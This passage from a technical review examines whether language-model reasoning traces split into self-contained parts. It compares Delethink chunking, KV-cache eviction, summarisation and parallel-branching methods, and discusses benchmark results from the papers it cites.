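Aghajohari and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning with the deletions in place, for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. They also trained the same model on ordinary traces of up to 24K tokens. The Delethink model scored higher than this second model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, and about the same or slightly higher on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A third model, trained on ordinary traces of at most 8K tokens, did 5.5% worse than the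 Delethink model, so the text after the first chunk does contribute.

With the total held at 24K tokens, chunks of 4K worked almost as well as chunks of 8K. Chunks of 2K started with much lower accuracy and stayed behind throughout training, but still ended above the original model. Training can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost by using very short chunks.

A final run raised the limit from 5 chunks to 23, for a total of 96K tokens. After 150 more steps on harder problems, the model reached 49% on AIME 2024. Its traces averaged 36K tokens on AIME 2024 and 42K on AIME 2025, which means seven to nine resets per trace, so the worry about short traces applies least to this run.

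Aghajohari and colleagues say the model learns to write, near the end of each chunk, the information it will need after the reset. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because training could equally have favoured methods whose parts are short enough to finish within one chunk. Comparing the ends of chunks before and after training would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Crosswords

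The crossword test was an attempt to make Delethink fail. The solver must remember every word it has entered, because each one restricts the words that cross it. The models had no extra training for this test.

With both GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Delethink did about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7×7 puzzles but worse on 14×14 puzzles. The chart in the conference version of the paper by Aghajohari and colleagues appears to show that Qwen3 got 32.2% of the words right with Delethink and 32.7% without it on the small puzzles, and 19.7% with it and 24.2% without it on the large ones. These figures are for 16K chunks, and the loss was greater with 8K chunks.

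The paper's explanation is that the grid and the filled entries can exceed the carryover. That seems doubtful for the grid. A 14×14 grid has 196 cells, so even at two tokens per cell it takes about 400 tokens, while a 16K chunk carries 8K forward. Candidate words for the open clues would add to this, but probably not twenty times as much. A simpler explanation is that the models don't write out the whole grid often enough. A word entered 10K tokens ago disappears unless the model has copied it since. If so, the state fits in the carryover, and the problem is that ordinary reasoning traces don't keep it in one place.

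### Why a sliding window is a different test

Some models already use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the previous w tokens. A variant called streaming attention also lets each token attend to the prompt. Both resemble Delethink, but they allow information to pass in a way that Delethink prevents.

Suppose the prompt is A B, the model has written C D E F, and the window is two tokens wide. When the model writes G, it can attend to E and F but no longer to C. But it computed its internal state at E while it could still attend to C, so information from C can reach G through E, even if the word at E has nothing to do with C.

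Delethink deletes C and D, discards all the stored states, and has the model reread A B E F before it writes G. Any information from C that G depends on must now be in the text of E and F. Aghajohari and colleagues write in an appendix that Delethink requires explicit state passing, while a sliding window can retain information implicitly.

Delethink tests the modular picture better than a sliding window does, because that picture requires that the results carried forward could be written down. A model with a sliding window might keep a number in its internal states for thousands of tokens without repeating it, and a fresh solver reading the recent text would not find it.

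### Removing tokens from the cache

A model stores keys and values for each token it processes in the KV cache. A token's key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. Cache eviction deletes some of these entries. Unlike Delethink, it can keep an early token's entries while deleting a recent one's. Like a sliding window, it also keeps states that the network computed while the deleted text was in view.

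A common approach is to keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) compared several methods and found that attention-based ones worked very well for reasoning models, sometimes better than keeping the full cache. With small cache budgets, however, eviction could make the traces longer.

Later results are less favourable. *AbridgeKV* (2026) tested simple rules that keep 128 of every 512 entries, choosing the most recent, the most attended or a random selection. These rules lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. R-KV, a more sophisticated method, lost less accuracy but made the model write more. The model tends to work out a needed result again when it has been deleted. With room for 4,096 tokens, it wrote 40% more text than with the full cache, and 32% of the attempts reached the length limit. With room for 2,048, it wrote 69% more,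 and 56% reached the limit.

A model sometimes never finishes reasoning after most of its trace has been deleted. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) studied three reasoning models and found that on two of them, most of the accuracy lost to eviction came from attempts that ran to the limit without an answer. At the smallest budget, 91% of Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME problems ended this way.

Three findings bear on which tokens have to stay:

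- **Tokens that the model reads late.** *AvoKV-E* (2026) gives tokens time to become useful before it evicts them, and also considers how much damage the loss of their values would do. It matched or beat the methods it was compared with on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with the largest gains at the tightest budgets. Past attention is a poor guide to such tokens, for the same reason that receiver heads can miss a number that is used only once.
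- **Tokens with unusually large values.** *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that evicting a small number of these sent models into repetitive loops. Protecting them, and adding some randomness to the other choices, beat the strongest eviction method by more than 4% with a cache a quarter of the usual size.
- **Many tokens, even if only roughly.** In 17 of 18 settings, Li got better results from storing more tokens at low numerical precision than from storing fewer tokens in the same memory. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of attempts that hit the limit from 91% to 40%.

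The modular picture could still be right, even though the last finding seems to count against it. Later steps may need only a few carried results, but keeping exact copies of those is enough only if the eviction rule can identify them, and it has to select tokens before anyone knows which ones the model will need. When that selection is unreliable, keeping a rough copy of every token is a sensible precaution, even if only a few matter.

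The loops are also ambiguous, because there is no evidence that the tokens with large values contain results. They may instead help the network work normally, in which case losing them would derail a trace even if its parts were self-contained.

A cache of 2,048 tokens does a lot of harm, yet the distilled models got by with a Delethink carryover of 1K. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and problems differ, but two differences between the methods may help explain the results. The cache limit applies at every moment, whereas Delethink lets the visible text grow back to 8K between resets. The carryover is also continuous text that a model can read, while eviction leaves scattered fragments.

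### Replacing the text with a summary

Delethink keeps only the end of each chunk, whereas a summary can draw on the whole chunk. In *InftyThink* (2025), the model reasons for a limited stretch, writes a short summary, and then continues from only the problem and that summary. To produce training examples, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, summarised pieces of ordinary traces.

*InftyThink+* adds reinforcement learning that rewards a whole series of reasoning stretches based on the final answer, so an early summary gets credit if it helps the model succeed later. The training examples have stretches of up to 6K tokens and summaries of up to 1K, a quarter of what Delethink usually carries over. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two models after reinforcement learning.

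| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Ordinary | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | With summaries | 50.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary | 50.3 | 38.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | With summaries | 52.3 | 39.5 | 49.0 |

Summaries don't lower accuracy here, and they raise it considerably for the smaller model. Reasoning is also longer with summaries (23.4K tokens versus 18.3K for the smaller model on AIME 2024), so some of the gain may come from the extra text.

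Yan and colleagues also tested whether the position of the cuts matters. The model normally decides when to summarise. Forcing a summary after 5K tokens, or at a random point between 3K and 6K, lowered the trained 1.5B model's accuracy on the two AIME sets by 2 to 3 points. The modular picture predicts a drop, because a cut in the middle of a calculation can leave more to carry forward. In the bits trace, it left seven items instead of three. But the effect is small, and some of it may come from the unfamiliar interruptions, since the model had trained with its own timing. Before reinforcement learning, the interruptions lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

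A third test replaced the model's own summaries with ones written by a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. The trained model apparently writes summaries that suit the way it continues reasoning. A useful summary may therefore contain more than the results a careful outsider would list, such as hints about what to try next.

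### Is a summary better than the last few thousand tokens?

Yan and colleagues report that their 1.5B model outperforms Delethink on both AIME sets throughout training. They call the comparison like for like because both methods use the same starting model and reinforcement-learning problems. However, they took Delethink's results from its paper, and their own model was first trained to imitate a large collection of traces with summaries, a step Delethink doesn't require. The advantage may be real, but we can't attribute all of it to the summaries.

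*Reasoning Cache* compares its own method with Delethink on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without training either, and finds that its method does better at every budget. The paper attributes this partly to Delethink stopping as soon as the model gives a final answer, which often leaves some of the budget unused, and partly to its prompts starting in the middle of an old trace, which is unlike anything in the model's training. Neither reason is about missing information, so we can't infer much from this result about whether 2K or 4K tokens contain enough information.

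*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports that "Markovian Thinking" levels off at about 93% on AIME 2025. But the method it describes by that name adds previous answers to the context and lets the reasoning accumulate. That is nearly the opposite of Delethink, so the result isn't evidence against deletion.

The clearest comparison comes from a much simpler task. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave the 1.5B model a single prompt with 64 multiplications to solve in order. No multiplication depends on another, so the model only needs to carry forward its place in the list. Every 2,048 tokens, they replaced the trace with at most 256 tokens.

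| What the model keeps besides the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole trace | 46.9% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens (Delethink) | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written note of progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

With its whole trace in view, the model got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, so earlier text can hurt performance even when it contains everything the model needs. But the model scored 13.5 points lower with the most recent 256 tokens than with a one-sentence note of which problems were done and which one was in progress. As with the crosswords, the difficulty is making sure the necessary information is kept.

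In one failure, an untrained summary presented the current multiplication as if it were a complete problem, so the model solved it and treated the whole task as finished. Only 51.8% of the untrained summaries stated which problems were done, compared with 90.0% of the trained ones.

### What a summary has to preserve

Cao and Xie trained their summariser without checking any answers. They wanted the model to continue from the summary as it would have continued from the full text. Formally, the distribution of the next tokens given the summary should be close, in KL divergence, to the distribution given the full text. This is one way to define precisely when a note is sufficient.

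Used directly, this goal strongly favoured copying the last few tokens of the trace, at the risk of losing information that the model would need later. Cao and Xie therefore gave each later token the weight

w = max(0, ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | recent text only)).

A token counts only if the model predicts it better from the full text than from the recent text alone. Suppose the model gives a digit a probability of 0.9 based on the full text and 0.1 based on the recent text. The digit's weight is then ln 9, or about 2.2. An ordinary word that the model predicts equally well from both gets a weight of zero.

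Copying works well under the unweighted goal, which is consistent with the attention-blocking results. In those results too, an average could hide the few tokens that depend on distant text.

Cao and Xie used the weighted goal to train summarisers for the 1.5B model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using only the first 4K tokens of each trace. At a budget of 32K tokens, their method improved on ordinary reasoning in all nine settings, across mathematics problems and three kinds of puzzle, by up to 7.7 points. At 128K tokens, the gain on three years of AIME problems was 10 points. Both models have a fairly short effective context, so removing old text can help them more. For stronger models, the main evidence is still Delethink's near match when using 16K chunks, but we don't know how many of those traces lost any text.

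## Can parts of the reasoning be done by solvers that do not see the rest?

Delethink deletes most of a trace, but each chunk can still use a short note carried over from the previous one. Solvers that work on different parts of a problem at the same time cannot use anything the others discover until they have finished. Running parts in parallel is therefore a stricter test of their independence than deletion, because the parts must not need anything from each other.

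In the bits trace, five solvers could each work out one of the five products in the decimal conversion. The addition needs all five products, and finding the number of bits needs the sum. The digit shortcut and the conversion could also run in parallel, since neither uses a number from the other. But a solver would have to see both results, 20 and 19, to notice that they conflict.

A trace can be modular even if its parts can't run in parallel without losing accuracy. In column addition, for example, each column is close to an ideal module, but it can't start until the column to its right has produced the carry. A solver could work out both cases, with and without a carry, and discard one, but that takes extra work. So running parts in parallel without losing accuracy is good evidence that they are modules, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that they aren't.

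### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the proposal that many workers who each see very little can together do thinking that would be too hard for any one of them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano promoted the idea, and Ought, a non-profit, set out to test it. In a typical scheme, a worker splits a question into smaller ones and hands each to another worker who sees nothing else. Those workers can split their questions again, and they pass their answers back up the tree. The proposal requires that hard questions can be divided well in some way, but not that people or models normally think in separable parts. A chain of thought whose steps depend heavily on one another therefore wouldn't refute it.

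Ought's early experiments provide little evidence about isolation. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes only informal experiments in which a single user did the whole breakdown. Someone who has written all the subquestions remembers them, so the answer to one can draw on the others. Ought planned a test with about five people to find out how much harder the task becomes under true isolation. GreaterWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the organisation, also lists later work on evaluating arguments in this way and on solving mathematics problems by relay. In a relay, each person passes the work to the next, so the process is more like Delethink than a set of isolated workers.

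Isolation is easier to enforce with language models, because a program can control exactly which text each copy of the model receives.

### Teaching a model to branch

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, come closest to factored cognition. They train a small model on the number game Countdown. The model's parent thread can start several child threads, each of which sees only the message the parent writes for it. To make 27 from 22, 26, 31 and 53, for example, a parent could add 22 and 31 and ask a child to make 27 from 53, 53 and 26. The child can find 53 ÷ 53 + 26 without seeing what else the parent has tried. It returns only its solution, or no solution if it fails. The model learned this from 500,000 examples generated by a search program, which chose the branches.

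*Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,000 ordinary reasoning traces on mathematics and science problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro outlines each trace, marks which steps don't depend on each other, and moves those steps into parallel branches. It also rewrites the branches so that they don't refer to one another, and removes words such as "Similarly" that imply an order. The team then fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on the rewritten traces.

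In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 do similar work on traces by Qwen3-8B. They obtained 959 good parallel traces from 53,000 and used them to train Qwen3-8B. The trained model then attempted all 53,000 problems with its own branches, and the researchers trained on the 17,491 attempts that were correct and properly formatted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a small bonus for correct answers that made good use of parallel threads.

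*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the ThreadWeaver traces but distinguishes two kinds of branch. Subtasks are parts that the solution needs all of, like the five products in the bits trace. Trials are alternative attempts, and perhaps only one will work. Gemini 3 Flash labels the branches, and Qwen3-8B writes additional trials.

| System | What a branch can read | What the main thread gets back |
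|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (Pan and colleagues) | Only the parent's message | The solution, if the branch found one |
| Multiverse | The problem, all earlier text and the plan for the branches | The full text of every branch |
| ThreadWeaver | The same as in Multiverse | The full text of every branch |
| Parason | Apparently the same | The full text of every branch |

In the last three systems, the branches are isolated only from each other. A branch that starts after 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning can read all 10,000, including any abandoned attempts. Accurate answers show that parallel branches don't need each other's text, but they don't show that a branch needs little context. Only the Countdown experiment tests both. *Second Thought* (2026) notes that some methods isolate the branches even less, letting them share an attention cache.

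The systems also treat failed attempts differently. Removing failed branches from wrong traces made the models more accurate, which supports having children return nothing when they fail. But the parent then can't learn from the failure. Parason keeps every trial visible to the main thread so that it can use what the trial revealed.

### Accuracy and speed

The best measure of speed here is the length of the longest path, which is all the text outside the branches plus the longest branch in each parallel block. This text has to be written in sequence, however many computers are available.

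Multiverse is about as accurate as a model trained on the same data without branches. It solves 53.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 54.6% for the other model, and 45.8% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 45.0%. Its total text is only 1.15 to 1.18 times as long as its longest path, so even unlimited hardware would save little time.

Lian and colleagues compare ThreadWeaver with the same base model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The speed-up in the table is the average of the speed-ups on individual problems, so it can differ from the ratio of the two average lengths.

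| Problems | Accuracy, sequential / parallel | Longest path in tokens, sequential / parallel | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% / 79.9% | 19.4K / 16.9K | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% / 60.5% | 24.6K / 24.0K | 1.03 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% / 91.4% | 7.2K / 6.4K | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% / 43.7% | 10.6K / 7.3K | 1.53 |
| Average of six sets | 72.2% / 71.9% | 15.1K / 13.2K | 1.22 |

The longest traces gain the least from parallel branches. Lian and colleagues explain that many Minerva problems contain independent calculations or checks, while other problems are inherently sequential. In a test on 50 MATH problems, spreading the branches over four GPUs cut the average time from 162 to 142 seconds.

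Parason reports a much higher acceleration, about 1.7, but this is the ratio of the model's total text to its own longest path, and a model can raise it by writing more branches. That seems to be what happened. Reinforcement learning with the strongest reward for trials raised the ratio from 1.27 to 1.71, while the total grew from roughly 18K to 27K tokens. The average longest path also grew, from 14.1K to 15.7K tokens, so an answer took longer to reach than before.

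A comparison with an ordinary sequential model is more informative. On the four benchmarks that both papers use, the sequential model of Lian and colleagues averages 81.1% with 16.3K tokens. Parason's most accurate version averages 84.7% with a longest path of 14.5K tokens, and a version with a penalty for long paths averages 83.8% with 12.1K. This suggests a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 times and a gain in accuracy that may come from the extra attempts. The figures come from separate papers, so small differences between them don't mean much.

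The results are more striking on Countdown, where the branching model solves 83.4% of the problems with a context window of 4,096 tokens and the sequential one solves 60.0%. This is partly because the sequential model has to fit its whole search into one window, while the branching model has a window for each thread. When both can generate 20,000 tokens in total, and the sequential model's answer is chosen by a vote over several attempts, the gap narrows to 80.1% against 66.6%. Below about 4,000 tokens, the branching model does worse because it uses some of its tokens to organise the threads.

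### How much of an ordinary trace can run in parallel?

Yang and colleagues examined traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found that over 98% of them contained branches that could run in parallel, about seven per trace. These counts don't measure how much of the text is in the branches, which could be seven sentences or most of the trace.

The measured ratios give a rough idea. If the total text is S times as long as the longest path, the share of the text off that path is

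1 − 1/S.

This puts 13% to 15% of Multiverse's text off the path, and 20% of ThreadWeaver's on AIME 2024, where its ratio is 1.25. The share inside branches is larger, because the longest branch of each block stays on the path. If every block in Multiverse had two equally long branches, the branches would contain 26% to 31% of the text. Parason's ratio of 1.71 puts 42% off the path, but its training rewarded branching and probably added attempts that an ordinary trace wouldn't contain.

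These figures all describe models that learned to branch, so they aren't counts for ordinary traces. The models may miss many opportunities to branch. Yang and colleagues suspect that their model branches less in long outputs partly because few of its training examples exceed 16K tokens. On the other hand, the rewriting may have created some of the independence. If a branch originally began with "Similarly" and reused a method from its neighbour, the rewritten version has to restate the method or get it from the shared plan. The result is a valid parallel solution, but the original passage depended on its neighbour.

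Researchers also disagree about what the branches are. Yang and colleagues classify 79% as collective, meaning that every branch contributes to the result, and 19% as selective, meaning that perhaps only some do. These categories correspond closely to subtasks and trials. But Zhang and colleagues label 68.5% of DeepSeek-R1's parallelisable steps as trials on one set of mathematics problems, and 73.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects. The two studies differ in their problems, units of counting and annotators. Some passages could also be classified as either. For example, working through three cases is a subtask if the proof needs all three, but a trial if the model is looking for one that works.

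The distinction matters because trials are in principle the easier kind to isolate. A fresh attempt at a Game of 24 puzzle needs only the four numbers. But an attempt in a trace often follows from the failure of the last one, and a model that has just reached 28 may next try to reduce the result by 4. Attempts that run in parallel cannot use each other's results in this way. Running more of them can compensate by covering more possibilities, but this replaces the dependency with extra search.

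### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) isolate solvers from the rest of the reasoning about as completely as possible. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in the experiment.

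The model, GPT-4.1-mini, makes one move per call. The prompt contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt includes none of the reasoning behind earlier moves.

Even a very small error rate would ruin a sequence of this length, so the system, called MAKER, samples several answers for each move. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong, and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

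chance of the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes, as Meyerson and colleagues did, lowers the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves to about 99.9%. Their run contained no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

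This works because Meyerson and colleagues knew how to divide the task before it started. Every step is one move, and the strategy determines which move is right. The state is also small and explicit, since the positions of 20 disks fit on one line and nothing else about the past affects the next move. A model reasoning through a competition problem has neither advantage. It has to find the strategy along the way, and nobody can list in advance everything a later step will need.

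Meyerson and colleagues also separate execution, which the experiment tests, from the insights that produce a plan. The moves run in sequence because each needs the position that the last one left, and only the votes run in parallel. The experiment is very strong evidence that a model can work from a tiny state carried from one step to the next, but it doesn't test whether separate parts can proceed without each other's results.

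### When the state is enough but the model still fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied one-move isolation to a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. The prompt again contains the best strategy and the current position, so in principle each call has all the information it needs.

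Nevertheless, o4-mini completed only 16% of its attempts at n = 12, even with voting. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and on those moves voting makes the right choice even less likely. By the formula above, if each vote is right 40% of the time, voting with a lead of three picks the right move only 23% of the time, and a longer lead lowers that further. Since no later call can undo a move, one such move is enough to ruin the solution.

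When the single-move votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. They then settle the disputed move by a vote among these longer attempts. At n = 12, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, so writing out more moves gives the model a chance to detect the error and revise the move.

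Different models find different moves difficult, so the difficulty probably doesn't come from missing information. A position can contain everything a solver needs from the earlier steps and still be a poor starting point for a particular model. So when an isolated solver fails, it is risky to conclude that the problem can't be divided at that point.

Isolation still helped overall, as asking for one move per call generally worked better than letting the model make as many moves as it wanted before restarting from the current position. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles, apparently because a longer run could start at an easy position and continue through a difficult one.

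### Dividing a finished trace and dividing an unsolved problem

Methods that start from ordinary traces choose the branch points after the problem has been solved. An annotator who can read the whole trace can see which calculations turned out to be independent, which attempts failed, and what each passage was for, which is information the solver did not have when it started.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their format with a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 makes 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. The model tries several combinations that fail before it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The rewritten version begins with a plan that lists three subtasks, one of which is to try dividing 9 × 10 and use the remaining 6 and 9. That subtask already contains most of the solution, so a model that could write this plan at the start would hardly need the other branches.

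Another problem is that dividing a trace well can speed up work that a better division of the problem would leave out, as in an example from Yang and colleagues. The task is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator have a product of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The trace works out how many times each prime divides 20!, and the rewritten version gives each prime its own branch. These calculations are independent of one another, but the answer depends only on the number of different primes, because all the copies of a prime must go either into the numerator or into the denominator. There are eight primes, which gives 2⁸ = 256 fractions, half of them below 1.

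This supports the objection that finding the split may require the whole context. Knowing that two parts are independent requires understanding how they fit into the solution, which may be most of the work on a hard problem. Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models are bad at finding such splits. When they asked two models to write their reasoning in explicit parallel form, the models produced about 90% fewer parallel structures than their ordinary traces contained. A classifier applied to the final layer of three other models did no better than chance at predicting when a parallel structure was about to begin.

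Models can learn to split their reasoning into branches, and Multiverse learned to do so from only 1,000 examples in three hours of training. Lian and colleagues describe their rewritten traces as "post-hoc decomposition". To correct for this, they added a round of training on the model's own attempts, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 79.9% and slightly shortened the longest path. At inference time the model chooses its own branches, since no annotator is present and the problem is still unsolved.

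However, the main thread doesn't have to choose all the splits at the start. It can reason in sequence for thousands of tokens, identify three calculations that are now independent, hand them out, and continue with all the results in its context. If the split was poor, it can redo the work. This shows that a model can learn to find small divisions as it reasons, with the whole trace so far in its context. The modest speed-ups suggest that much of the reasoning, probably including the search for a way to divide the problem, stays in the main thread.

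There is only limited evidence that the Countdown model learned where to split its reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, but it also raised the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues fixed the number of threads at ten, accuracy was almost the same before and after this training (83.2% and 83.3%), so the improvement came from using more threads rather than from giving them better tasks.

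Meyerson and colleagues have begun a fuller test. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. They call the results promising. But there are well-known ways to split multiplication, which a model can recall without working out anything new about the problem. A comparable test on competition mathematics would require the model to commit to how it will split the problem before it starts solving, and then give each solver only its own piece. The parallel systems that do well on those problems instead let every branch read everything written before the split.
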